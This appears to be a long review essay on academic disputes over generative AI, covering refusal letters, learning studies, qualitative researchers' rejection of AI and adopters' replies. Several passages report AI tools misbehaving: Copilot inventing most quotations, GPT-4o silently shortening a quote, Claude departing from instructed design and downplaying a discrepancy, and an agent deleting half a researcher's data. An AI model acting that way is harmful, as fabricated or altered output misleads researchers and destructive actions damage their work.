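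Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm, and that human behaviour therefore contains patterns as hard as any in the puzzle. Human memory is small, so people work through long calculations on paper. If the training data include these written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. If the data leave them out, the task can become impossible for uninteresting reasons, such as having to predict a coded message without the key. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned, and nobody has proved it either way.

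His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his criticism in 2026, and van Rooij and colleagues have apparently not answered it in print. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) added an argument from evolution. A physical process has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, then either a fundamental and widely held assumption of computer science is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the sweeping statement in the 2024 abstract that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It counts less against the narrower claim about learning from recorded behaviour, because evolution did not work that way.

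The theorem would have had little bearing on what universities should buy even if it were sound, because it concerns whether a program behaves like a person. Chess programs beat all human players without playing like them, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that programs can master limited domains of this kind. A researcher who wants help with a statistical model does not need a program that resembles a human statistician.

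### Does using AI cost people their skills?

The letter's signatories state as a finding that AI use hinders learning and "deskills" critical thought. Their reading list includes Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which argued that operators who only watch an automated plant lose the skills they will need when the automation fails. Guest makes a similar point about students in *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, a Radboud University news item about the position paper. She says that students who learn through automation without finding out how things work will be helpless when something breaks, which she expects to happen often.

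An experiment in Turkish high schools provides some of the best evidence for this fear. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils mathematics practice, followed by an exam without AI. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4, which handed out answers, did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils with only their books and notes, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. Pupils whose version held back the answers and gave hints prepared with teachers did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well as the textbook group in the exam.

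A study with much weaker evidence received more publicity. In the same month as the letter, researchers at the MIT Media Lab reported on 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions and often could not quote from essays they had just finished. Only 18 people returned for the last session, in which some of them switched conditions. The study suggests that people engage less with an essay they did not write, but it can't show that the participants had lost an ability.

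Evidence about experienced professionals comes from medicine. An August 2025 study examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted. But the software was an image detector, not an LLM, and the researchers compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes at the centres could account for part of the fall.

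A trial at Harvard points the other way. Gregory Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students take one lesson in a class built around group problem-solving and another at home with an AI tutor. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to guide students one step at a time. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so it did not measure learning over a whole degree. It had already been published when Leon Furze, an Australian consultant who trains teachers to use AI, wrote in July 2025 that there was no direct evidence that generative AI improves learning.

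The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the letter's. Students learn less from an exercise when they let a chatbot do it, but those who work with a carefully built tutor may learn as much as before or more. The chatbots on students' own phones give the answer on request, so the letter's case against using them for assignments still holds, though its case against every use of AI in teaching does not.

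### Refusing in practice

Academics in Australia and the United States started another letter, *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), whose signatories pledge eight commitments. They will not use generative AI to mark work, give feedback or design courses. They will not promote university products built on models such as ChatGPT or Claude, spread hype, train students to replace their own effort with AI, or rewrite a curriculum to add "AI literacy". They also promise to respect students who refuse to use generative AI. By late November 2025 the letter had 1,061 verified signatures, including those of professors, schoolteachers, a historian and a learning designer.

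This letter is milder than the Dutch one because the educators who signed it mainly make commitments about their own conduct, whereas the Dutch signatories want universities to ban AI in assignments. Furze did not sign the educators' letter, but he defends them on this ground in *The Right to Resist*. He says that many people who called the letter a ban had plainly not read it, and that some seemed to have relied on a ChatGPT summary. He also finds it absurd to say that students will fall behind unless their literature teacher shows them how to write prompts, since the billionaires selling AI never had such lessons. He concludes that some teachers have good reasons to use the tools, others have good reasons not to, and both can work in the same institution.

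Some researchers also refuse to use generative AI, and *Nature* interviewed some of them for a careers feature, *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (5 May 2026). According to the subheading, they are tired of arguing about it. One interviewee, Tanisha Jowsey of Bond University in Australia, has written a position statement rejecting AI for reflexive qualitative research, in which the researcher's own interpretation is the method. Qualitative researchers have also published a separate letter on this kind of research. The feature illustrates a position but cannot show how many researchers hold it.

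On 8 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, the astrophysicist François Rincon begged tenured colleagues to give up generative AI. In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, Rincon (2026) interprets the release as marketing that plays on researchers' fear of missing out by suggesting that nobody can do competitive research without the company's products. He reports that younger colleagues felt sick about the takeover of their departments, and that older ones told him that refusing AI was "like refusing to use a computer". He is probably right that companies profit from this fear, but the fear is not always irrational. If the manuscripts contain correct and important theorems, mathematicians have good reason to worry about competing.

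People can support the Dutch letter without rejecting all AI. Peter Coles, a cosmologist at Maynooth University in Ireland who blogs as telescoper (2026), writes in *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia* that he signed the letter and agrees with all five demands, but that much research in his field would be impossible without machine learning. In his own courses, only supervised tests and exams count towards the grade, with no phones or laptops in the room. Although the letter calls the models useless, he lets students check their answers to ungraded exercises with ChatGPT if they think it will help.

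### Harvard in 2026

Harvard's leaders have urged adoption. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard AI Debate Heats Up* (2026) reports that, during the spring and summer, the university added a compulsory AI module to its first-year writing course, gave its members access to Anthropic's Claude and introduced a chatbot to advise new students on course choices. On the first day of the autumn term, President Alan Garber said he was "convinced" that AI would speed up the growth of knowledge beyond anything in history. The same day David Deming, dean of Harvard College, wrote to students in favour of "actively encouraging AI usage where it can deepen learning".

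Many of the teachers disagree. In a survey by the student newspaper, the *Crimson*, two thirds of the 463 members of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences who replied said that AI had had a negative effect on their classes, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Nearly nine in ten had received coursework that they knew or suspected a chatbot had written. These are the opinions of teachers who chose to reply, and they do not measure how much students learn. The rise within a year is harder to dismiss, unless the angriest teachers had become much more likely to respond. In a separate *Crimson* survey that spring, more than a third of students admitted to using AI in ways that broke course rules. That gives some support to Guest and colleagues' denial that all students are cheating, but it also shows that rules alone do not stop many of them.

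Criticism also came from outside. In August the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a report that warned of "cognitive surrender" among students and said that many uses of AI deprive them of the chance to learn. In September the philosopher Anastasia Berg of the University of California, Irvine, criticised Deming and the president of Dartmouth College in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* for treating the effects of AI on learning as inevitable. She wrote that redesigning college as an "AI incubator" shows "tech illiteracy".

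The two sides are closer on examinations than their language suggests. Deming wants teachers to move away from take-home exams and stop trying to detect AI, because detection damages trust. The Dutch signatories also say that policing students is not their job, although they do not explain how a ban on AI in assignments would work without it. Coles's supervised tests solve the problem for a mathematics course, but they suit literature or history less well, because students cannot research and redraft a long essay in an exam hall. In writing courses, Deming would accept or even encourage AI, and this is his real disagreement with the signatories.

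### Replies from colleagues who use the tools

One of the fuller replies to the position paper came from a psychologist who disclosed having worked on the reply with ChatGPT. Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025) argues that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. The blogger shares their worry about people who accept a chatbot's output as a finished product, but describes four uses that require more thought. Researchers who are weak in statistics can question a model about a method's assumptions. Students can practise arguing against it, and can have it explain a specialist text before they read the original. Non-native English speakers, such as the blogger, can have it polish their prose so that reviewers judge the ideas rather than the English.

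The last of these is the hardest for the letter's signatories to reject, because it concerns fairness between scholars and does not replace any of the thinking a degree is supposed to teach. The claim about statistics is plausible, but the blogger offers no data, and someone who cannot check the method may not be able to check an explanation of it either. Snoswell and Burgess made the same objection to Galactica.

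Guest and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the post, but their paper largely answers it. The blogger defines a critical user as one who checks and discloses, whereas Guest and colleagues argue that a person can check every sentence and still break the principles of transparency, independence and responsibility, because these concern who made the tool and how, including a company's hidden code and its use of other people's writing. They tell colleagues who say that resistance is pointless that "inevitability" is the industry's own sales pitch. In Radboud University's account, Van Rooij adds that universities often bring AI into classrooms without debate or consent, and Guest says that large numbers of students would favour a ban.

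Guest also said there, in September 2025, that AI cannot produce real academic work of quality. A year later this was false at least in mathematics, where AI systems had solved famous open problems. The case for restraint does not depend on that claim. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (2026), the cosmologist Roberto Trotta expects AI to be indispensable for analysing data from new observatories but still wants researchers to use it with restraint.

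### Tobacco, petroleum and a tool with uses

Guest and van Rooij often compare AI with tobacco. For decades, Guest explains, cigarette companies cited university research they had funded as evidence that their products were healthy. Van Rooij says that the AI industry now funds much of the research on AI and could distort it in the same way. Before ChatGPT existed, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had likened technology companies' funding of academics to the tobacco industry's. It cites a Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on AI. Such an instruction is more worrying than a grant because it changes what researchers write.

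The comparison works as an argument about money, however useful LLMs turn out to be. Drug companies sell medicines that save lives, and the trials they pay for still tend to favour their own products. Journals respond by making authors declare their funding and register their trials in advance, and governments pay for independent trials. Universities could ask for the same safeguards in research on AI. Industry-funded research does not always favour the industry, though. Apple, which the Dutch signatories name among the companies whose AI universities should resist, paid for the puzzle experiment that critics of LLMs welcomed more eagerly than almost any other.

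The tobacco comparison works less well as an argument about the product. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, no redesign has made them safe, and no university needs them. If the same were true of LLMs, resisting them everywhere would make sense, which is why the letter's word "useless" matters so much. But the Turkish experiment showed that a change of design could remove the harm to pupils' learning, and a correct proof from a chatbot is useful. The comparison therefore supports keeping companies' money out of research and chatbots out of exercises meant to build a skill, but it does not support banning chatbots from laboratories.

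Petroleum, which the signatories also mention, is a better comparison, and so are the combustion engines in the 2025 preprint. Engines were very useful and did much of their harm to people who weren't driving. Governments mostly left them in use but took the lead out of petrol, limited exhaust, taxed fuel and closed some streets to cars. Universities could similarly permit LLMs for some kinds of work, forbid them for others, and make suppliers disclose how much energy they use and whose writing they trained on. This is far from the letter's first demand, but it would satisfy much of the rest.

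The comparison with petroleum also gives a reason for caution even if the tools are good. Cities grew up around the car, and by the time people understood the damage it did, they could not easily manage without it. Guest and colleagues make this point, writing that society "struggles to put the genie back in the bottle". A university that drops its writing courses, or lets one company's chatbot become the way its students get advice, will find that decision hard to reverse, especially if the chatbot is useful.

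## Qualitative researchers against generative AI in interpretive analysis

In October 2025, 419 qualitative researchers rejected generative AI for analysis that depends on the researcher's own interpretation. Their objection is narrower than that of the Dutch signatories, who object to AI throughout the university. Qualitative researchers study people mainly through interviews, observation and documents, and they interpret what people say instead of measuring it. Some researchers who use AI this way have replied with figures showing that AI and human analysts largely agree. Critics answer that this kind of research does not aim for agreement.

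### Reflexive thematic analysis

In thematic analysis, a researcher reads material such as interviews with patients about their hospital care several times, attaches short labels, called codes, to passages that seem important, groups the codes into broader patterns, called themes, and writes an account of each theme with quotations. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke described this procedure in 2006, and researchers in many fields now use it.

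Some qualitative researchers treat coding as a kind of measurement. Two people code the same transcripts separately and check how often their codes match. High agreement, or "intercoder reliability", suggests that the codes describe something in the transcripts rather than one coder's prejudices. Braun and Clarke reject this check for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis. They hold that meaning is not fixed in the data, so there is no single correct coding, and that the researcher's background is a resource for the analysis. A nurse and a former patient may read the same transcript differently without either being mistaken. Each should tell readers who she is, what she assumed and how she arrived at her themes.

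Braun and Clarke also distinguish themes from topics in a 2023 editorial, which Glessmer (2026) summarises in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*. "Good experiences in healthcare" is a topic, which a researcher could have written down before meeting any patients. "Validation of my personhood" is a theme, because it is an interpretation of what the good experiences had in common. Since themes are interpretations, Braun and Clarke dislike reports that themes "emerged", which imply that the themes were already in the transcripts.

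Researchers call the measuring approach "small q" and the interpretive one "Big Q", terms that Louise Kidder and Michelle Fine introduced in 1987. Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, explain that small-q researchers want results that others can replicate and regard the researcher's influence as a bias to remove. Big Q researchers judge a study by whether its methods fit its assumptions and how openly it describes them. They can still criticise a colleague for misquoting a patient or ignoring an interview that doesn't fit the analysis.

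*To Police or to Guide* (2026), a study of how computer science instructors make rules about AI, describes its analysis in detail instead of reporting a reliability score. The three researchers state their own interest in the subject and say that their findings are not meant to represent a wider population.

Reviewers who are used to experiments often ask for a coder agreement score anyway. *Being Really Confidently Wrong* (Clarke, Braun and colleagues, 2024) collects accounts from 163 qualitative researchers of reviews that did not fit their methods. Many had explained the mismatch to the journal, and when this failed, some gave in and knowingly compromised their research. The team used social media to recruit people to write about bad reviews, so the survey cannot show how common such reviews are. The accounts do show that the dispute over coder agreement is older than the one over AI.

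### The statement in *Qualitative Inquiry*

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the objection in five pages. Tanisha Jowsey, whom *Nature* later interviewed about refusing AI, wrote it with Braun, Clarke, the sociologist Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine, who had helped to coin the two terms. They circulated the text as an open letter before the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* published it. According to the abstract, 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries signed it. Bond University's *Drowning in the Tech Tsunami?* (2025), a notice of a webinar by Jowsey, gives the same figures. An article in *Times Higher Education* gives 38 countries for the same 419 signatures, which is probably a mistake.

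They argue that generative AI predicts text statistically and cannot make meaning, which is Bender and Koller's argument applied to a research method. They also argue that people should do research about people, and that the AI industry damages the environment and exploits workers, many of them in the Global South. They conclude that "only a human can undertake reflexive qualitative analytical work" and that AI is inappropriate in every phase of it, including the first round of coding.

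The statement's scope is less clear than its title. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) points out that the statement also says "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", with no mention of reflexive methods. This ambiguity has let opponents argue against a ban on AI in all qualitative research, though the abstract doesn't propose one.

The claim about harm fits the narrower scope badly. A data centre uses the same electricity whether a researcher asks a chatbot for an interpretation or a count of topics, so an objection on this ground ought to cover both. The signatories recognise that the claim is ethical rather than methodological. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, they call it "interconnected" with the other two claims and especially important in light of them. This makes sense if they mean that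 harm to others is harder to excuse when the tool cannot do the job, but then the claim about harm depends on the claims about method.

In November 2025, *Business & Society* published a similar refusal, *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship*, which argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the resulting knowledge.

### Ninety-six per cent agreement

The most widely read reply was probably Goh (2026), *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, published in *Times Higher Education* in January. It cites a study by researchers at Arizona State and Penn State universities, who used AI to help analyse 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's small-group discussions. The AI agreed with expert analysts 96 per cent of the time on how the children were reasoning. James Goh discloses in the article that he is chief executive of AILYZE,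 which sells an AI platform for qualitative research, so he has a commercial interest in the letter's failure.

An agreement rate of 96 per cent is hard to interpret by itself, even for a researcher who believes in measuring agreement. Suppose two coders look for a rare kind of remark in 100 passages, and each marks five, with three in common. They agree on those three and on the 93 that neither marked, which makes 96 per cent, but they disagree on four of the seven that either marked. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here p_e is 0.905 and κ is about 0.58, usually considered moderate. Goh does not say how common the codes in the study were, so its 96 per cent may reflect much stronger agreement than in this example.

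The critics' objection would apply even to a perfect agreement score, because matching a person's coding is not evidence of quality if no coding is the correct one. One reader commented under the article that anybody who makes coder agreement the criterion "has no idea what reflexive thematic analysis is". Some prominent adopters accept this point. Glessmer quotes Khuong Nguyen-Trung and Susanne Friese, who advocate the use of AI, as saying that using reliability scores to prove that AI works for such analysis is "a textbook definition of methodological incongruence".

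The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help with small-q coding, which the signatories don't dispute in their abstract. Karhu and colleagues think the models suit this work because researchers can catch invented or biased results by comparing the AI's codes with a person's or another model's.

Goh has a better argument, which does not depend on the 96 per cent figure. In one case the AI counted a child's anecdote as evidence for an argument. The human analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. Goh concludes that AI need not be reflexive itself because it can provoke reflexivity in researchers. A colleague who disagreed would have had the same effect, and reflexive researchers value such colleagues. However, Goh writes that the analysts had "wrongly" dismissed the anecdote, which assumes there was a right answer.

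*DeTAILS* (2025), a test of an AI tool for thematic analysis by its developers, reports that the tool supported some reflexive work, but that users often questioned the AI instead of their own assumptions. Checking the AI for mistakes is useful, but it differs from researchers asking why they had expected, for example, patients to be angry.

Goh also argues that AI lowers the cost of research. Without it, the schoolchildren's transcripts would have kept two research assistants busy for most of an academic year. Few teams can afford that, so the experiences of many patients, workers and migrants go unstudied. This is a strong argument for using AI on large collections, but a weaker one for using it in reflexive analysis, which researchers mostly apply to collections that one person can read closely. Karhu and colleagues worry that researchers under pressure to publish will drift towards small-q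 work because AI makes it faster.

Goh's title attributes the letter to identity, the idea being that these researchers won respect for slow manual work and now feel threatened. Some may, but the soundness of their argument doesn't depend on their motives or on Goh's company.

### Replies from other qualitative researchers

*Qualitative Inquiry* published at least four replies between February and June 2026. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the rejection should not be categorical. Its full title refers to "qualitative analysis" without the word "reflexive", so it covers more than the statement's title does. Showing that AI is useful somewhere in qualitative analysis would not contradict the statement's narrower position.

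In *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (2026), Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, accepts the signatories' main concerns, including those about meaning and the environment, but disputes that they justify a ban. She distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by a person with some help from AI, and wants researchers to ask who holds "epistemic authority", meaning who decides what the data mean. She would address the environmental harm through governance. Greenhalgh identifies the weakest point in the statement. A model's inability to make meaning rules out letting it decide what an interview means, but doesn't obviously rule out asking it to find a passage.

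Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, dispute the premise that researchers who use AI give up their own interpretation. They compare AI with the software that qualitative researchers have long used to organise their data, and argue that it can legitimately support researchers who keep close control of it. The comparison is only partly apt, because the older programs mostly store and retrieve codes that a person has assigned, whereas an LLM can propose the codes itself. Karhu and colleagues note that Friese represents a start-up in this market, which gives her a commercial interest.

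In a separate paper, which Glessmer summarises, Nguyen-Trung and Friese question the need for coding. They argue that people code because they cannot keep dozens of interviews in mind. A model can search all of them on request, so a researcher could discuss the data with it at length instead, check its answers against the transcripts and decide for herself which patterns matter. Nguyen-Trung and Friese agree with the critics that a chatbot cannot imitate the traditional procedure. A prompt such as "familiarise yourself with the data" makes sense only if the chatbot has a self that can become familiar with something.

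Their proposal is open to the same objection they raise against other users of AI. By Glessmer's account, they warn that researchers who skip manual coding may not know their data well enough to tell whether a conclusion follows from it. Someone who knows the interviews mainly through a model's summaries would have trouble noticing what a summary left out. Glessmer would use AI to find a half-remembered quotation, but fears that researchers short of time will accept summaries because they sound plausible.

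*Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?* (2026), by Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, disputes the premise that "generative AI" is one thing that people can accept or reject as a whole. Some models are open and run on a researcher's own computer, which partly addresses the objection about companies and protects interviewees' privacy, since the transcripts need not leave the university. Ibrahim and colleagues also place LLMs in a longer line of text-analysis programs, such as topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. They suggest asking a model for alternative readings of a passage, or for cases that contradict a theme. They would have researchers record their prompts, compare the model's results with data set aside for checking, and keep control of the interpretation. None of this requires the model to understand the text.

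Lupton and her co-authors do not seem to have answered these replies in print. De Paoli reports that Lupton did respond to earlier comments online, writing "AI Worship: the new Religion". That may describe some enthusiasts, but it does not answer Greenhalgh, who shares the signatories' concerns, or Ibrahim and colleagues, who want people to check everything a model produces.

### The Copilot test and De Paoli's repeat

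Jowsey had also tested Microsoft's Copilot. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) used five health studies whose researchers had published both a thematic analysis and at least some of the data. In September 2024 Jowsey's team uploaded each dataset to Copilot with one prompt asking for a complete thematic analysis in at most 800 words. Copilot took one or two minutes. On average, 58 per cent of the quotations it supplied did not exist in the data, and it drew most of its material from the first two or three pages of documents that sometimes ran to more than 150.

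The published human analyses were not perfect either. On average, 79 per cent of their quotations were exact, and the team could not find 15 per cent in the data. One of the five studies had released only 15 of its 54 interviews, which may explain some of the missing quotations.

The test is somewhat inconsistent with the statement. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues scored Copilot partly on how far its themes overlapped with those of the human researchers, a kind of comparison that the critics reject when Goh makes it. They also used a reporting checklist that Clarke and colleagues consider unsuitable for Big Q work. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence about reflexive analysis, but the invented quotations are a serious fault by any standard.

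Stefano De Paoli, of Abertay University in Scotland, develops open-source software for thematic analysis with LLMs. He blames the design of the test, because the team gave Copilot all the transcripts and all the phases of the analysis at once and did not revise the procedure in light of the results. He repeated the test on one of the five data sets, interviews about being a parent with traits of borderline personality disorder. In the original test, Copilot had produced eight themes about the parents and none about the professionals who support them, and had invented seven of its eight quotations.

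De Paoli gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one interview at a time. It produced 146 codes from the parents' interviews. Merging duplicates reduced these to 52, which the model grouped into eight themes. The professionals' interviews gave 49 codes after merging and six themes. When he analysed both groups together, he checked 21 of the 273 quotations and traced all of them to the transcripts, though the model had shortened four. In one, it dropped several words from the middle of a professional's complaint about childcare without marking the cut. By the Copilot test's scoring, 17 quotations were exact, four were modified and none were invented, which is about as good as the human researchers' result.

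GPT-4o came out in May 2024, before the Copilot test, so the improvement probably came more from the procedure than from a better model. The check was small, covering one dataset, and was done by someone who developed the method, but it shows that using an LLM does not inevitably produce invented quotations.

The themes are less impressive. GPT-4o produced "Emotional Challenges in Parenting" and "Support Systems and Community", which anyone could have listed before reading the interviews. The original researchers had some plain labels too, but they identified a "façade" as one way parents cope. Most of the model's themes are topics in Braun and Clarke's sense. De Paoli doesn't think his system did better than the original researchers, and he matched the two sets of themes mainly by their labels.

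De Paoli disputes the premise, which he calls metaphysical, that AI must understand a text before it can help analyse it. Following Alan Turing, who replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of how they behave, he asks whether a person and a model working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. This test is sensible for many purposes, but a reflexive researcher can object that "close enough" is another standard of matching, like Goh's 96 per cent.

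### What a better model could change

Part of the objection is conceptual. If reflexive thematic analysis means that a researcher examines how her own position shapes her reading, a program working alone cannot do it, however much the models improve. By this definition, the program's analysis is a different kind and needs another name, but that does not show it is worse.

The definition alone does not justify banning AI from every phase. A researcher who has read all her transcripts and written her own themes still has a position when she asks a model to find passages that contradict her. To rule out this use, the signatories need to show that such help weakens her reflection, for instance because she reads less closely or adopts the model's first suggestion. The experience of the *DeTAILS* users gives this empirical claim some support, but nobody has settled it. Researchers could test it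 without measuring agreement. Some analysts would work with a model and others without, and experienced readers who did not know which was which would judge the depth of the results.

Karhu and colleagues raise the problem that a human analyst can describe her background, but it is very difficult to say what a model's background is or how its training data affected a reading. A more capable model would not help with this. Publishing the training data would help only somewhat, since knowing which documents the model was trained on does not explain why it interpreted an interview as it did. The claim that generative AI causes environmental and labour harm depends on how companies behave. Karhu and colleagues cite Wheeler, who argues that individual researchers cannot be expected to resist these companies on their own.

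Some researchers already follow the signatories' advice. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a November study of how software engineering students experience their reliance on AI, cites Braun and Clarke's rejection, and its team did all the coding and theme-building without generative AI. It also cites studies that found AI poor at interpreting what people leave unsaid, a weakness that better models could overcome. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research* (2026), Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues recommend that AI help with the early stages of analysis while researchers keep the interpretation. The signatories reject this division for reflexive work because they believe interpretation begins with the first code.

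Karhu and colleagues advise against using generative AI for Big Q analysis unless the researcher is an expert in the philosophy of science, qualitative research and AI. They also admit that they would not enjoy managing an AI, and that many researchers take pleasure in building themes from the ground up. Their most persuasive reason is that a researcher who talks to people and works through their words learns things she probably would not learn from a model's output. A better model could write a better report on the thirty patients, but she would still not have done the reading that teaches her what to ask the next patient. Even Alexander Kustov, who urges academics to adopt AI, expects fieldwork to gain value.

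## "Academics Need to Wake Up on AI": adopters answer the critics

In early March 2026, Alexander Kustov, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, published ten theses on AI in social science under the title "Academics Need to Wake Up on AI". Until then, adopters had mostly answered one letter or paper at a time, but Kustov criticised academic scepticism in general. He reported more than a thousand responses, some of them threats. He also revealed that an AI agent had written the post from his own earlier posts.

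### Thirty theses

David Karpf, a political communication scholar who wrote one of the replies, summarises the post's main claim as being that much of academia is in denial about how good Claude Code has become at producing journal articles of 6,000 to 8,000 words, the usual unit of academic work. The way Kustov made the post was part of his case, because it showed that an agent could turn a scholar's published opinions into an essay that colleagues thought worth answering. It is weaker evidence that an agent can do research, since the agent had no data to collect and Kustov had already done the thinking.

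Two sequels brought the number of theses to thirty. In *Academics Need to Wake Up on AI, Part III*, a summary for economists, Velikov reports that Kustov wrote the second post himself and the third with Claude Code, working from his own notes over several rounds. Kustov recommends this kind of collaboration. He pledges to use the best LLMs and the best human colleagues he can find, the reverse of the pledges in the educators' letter, and calls it malpractice for researchers not to use current AI tools. The third post also describes an international studies convention in Columbus, Ohio, where tenured professors gave talks that he would have graded below a C. He was receiving death threats over the series at the time.

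### Have the critics tried an agent?

Adopters often say that critics judge AI without having used an agent. Kustov thinks academics still picture a student cheating with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, when the typical user is now a researcher who gives an agent a task, checks the result and sends it back for more work.

Some of the best figures come from *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March by Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Eighty-one per cent had used generative AI in their research, but only 20 per cent used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39 per cent among economists, 25 per cent among political scientists and 4 per cent in education. So Kustov was probably right that many critics had little experience of agents, but the user he called "typical" was still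 in the minority.

Anthropic recruited the respondents by email for a study that offered them subscriptions to Claude, and it warns that they are probably keener on AI than colleagues who did not reply. The true share was therefore probably below 20 per cent, though the question did not count people who use agents only through desktop apps. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, but not all its findings are favourable to its product. Users of agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers than others in the same field and career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic says they may have been more productive to begin with, and it is running a randomised experiment to find out.

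Inexperience cannot explain all the criticism, because some critics have tried agents. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the Cornell political scientist Thomas Pepinsky (2026) describes more than a year of testing AI tools, mainly to find out what they could not do. He thought Claude Code a likely "game-changer" because it cleaned data, ran regressions and drew graphs better and faster than he could. But in several tests it interpreted the results "incorrectly but provocatively", as if it were guessing what he hoped to find. He advises colleagues to give agents tasks that follow rules and to keep arguments and interpretation for themselves. His tests were informal and date from January, but they contradict the idea that everyone who tries an agent will be fully persuaded.

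Other users have doubts that better performance would not remove. Marcus Birkenkrahe uses AI heavily in his teaching. In *The babysitter problem in AI-assisted research* (2026), he is impressed by a seminar on writing manuscripts with Claude Code but still uneasy about its opacity and the "loss of process". The political scientist Miles Williams, in *Purity Tests for Academic Research Are Dirty*, has a chatbot annotate his code and proofread his drafts but writes the code himself, partly because doing so clarifies his thinking. He objects equally to colleagues who condemn any use of LLMs and to those who shamed social scientists after Anthropic's survey for adopting agents too slowly. His example also counts against the word "malpractice", because if his regression is correct and others can reproduce it, his writing the code himself harms nobody.

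### What changed the converts' minds

The most detailed account of a sceptic's conversion is COMBINE-lab's *The skeptic's guide to generative AI assisted coding*, which a computational biologist at the University of Maryland posted in February 2026. He had been an outspoken sceptic. He had given early models the programming projects from his classes, and they had failed or produced code that should embarrass an undergraduate. He tried again because experts he respected, some of them former sceptics, had changed their minds.

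He began by translating part of a small program from the programming language C++ into Rust, which took a day with the free version of Claude. He then turned to SSHash, a program for looking up short stretches of genetic sequence. One of his doctoral students had started a Rust version about two years earlier and never finished it. Claude completed one in about two days while he supervised between meetings, and it ran roughly as fast as the original. Translating a larger program took another day and a half, and the new version's results on test data matched the old one's completely.

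Before the two versions matched, one sequence fragment gave different results in each. Claude suggested that the difference was minor, but he insisted on an explanation. Claude traced it to a rare arithmetic error in the original C++ program, which he then corrected. He also caught mistakes by Claude, such as replacing a compact data structure with a bulkier one that was slower to search, despite instructions to copy the original design. A beginner would probably have missed this, so he worries about an "expertise cliff" if students never do the laborious work that taught him to notice such things. He still thinks AI companies violated copyright on a massive scale.

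Chris Blattman, a political economist at the University of Chicago, had ignored Claude Code because he is not a programmer. Velikov recounts in *Chris Blattman X Post on Claude Code Adoption* that within four weeks Blattman was using it to manage email, projects and overdue reminders. Blattman also cut the time to draft a proposal from 12 hours to one or two, according to Velikov's *Chris Blattman Thread*. Velikov calls Claude Code an "experience good", meaning people can judge its value only by using it.

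Both men changed their minds after trying an agent on their own problems. The biologist's evidence is better because the old program supplied the right answers, so any error would show up as a mismatch. Blattman reported saving time, which does not show whether the proposals were as good. People who give up on an agent after a month are also less likely to write about it, so conversion stories cannot show how often people change their minds. They do show that for some academic work the gains are too large to dismiss as advertising.

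### Messing and Tucker's calmer case

The political scientists Solomon Messing and Joshua Tucker wrote *The train has left the station* for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, in the same month as Kustov's first post. They too think AI agents will transform social science, but they give the problems equal space, and they wrote the article without AI.

In one month, they used agents to turn a bare implementation of a statistical method into a documented software package, which took just over a day. An agent also produced a twenty-page report, with analyses and code, on how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, in under an hour. The researcher writes instructions in a file, and the agent proposes a plan for the researcher to approve or change before it starts. They say that quality can fall the longer an agent works on a task in one session, so users have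 it log its main decisions.

Messing once asked an agent to tidy some files, and it deleted half his data, which he later recovered. The two also expect researchers to spend much more time checking output, and fear that their own technical skills will decline. They cite an informal estimate that a full day of using an agent may take about as much electricity as running a dishwasher. This is small compared with a laboratory's other consumption, but it excludes the electricity used to train the models.

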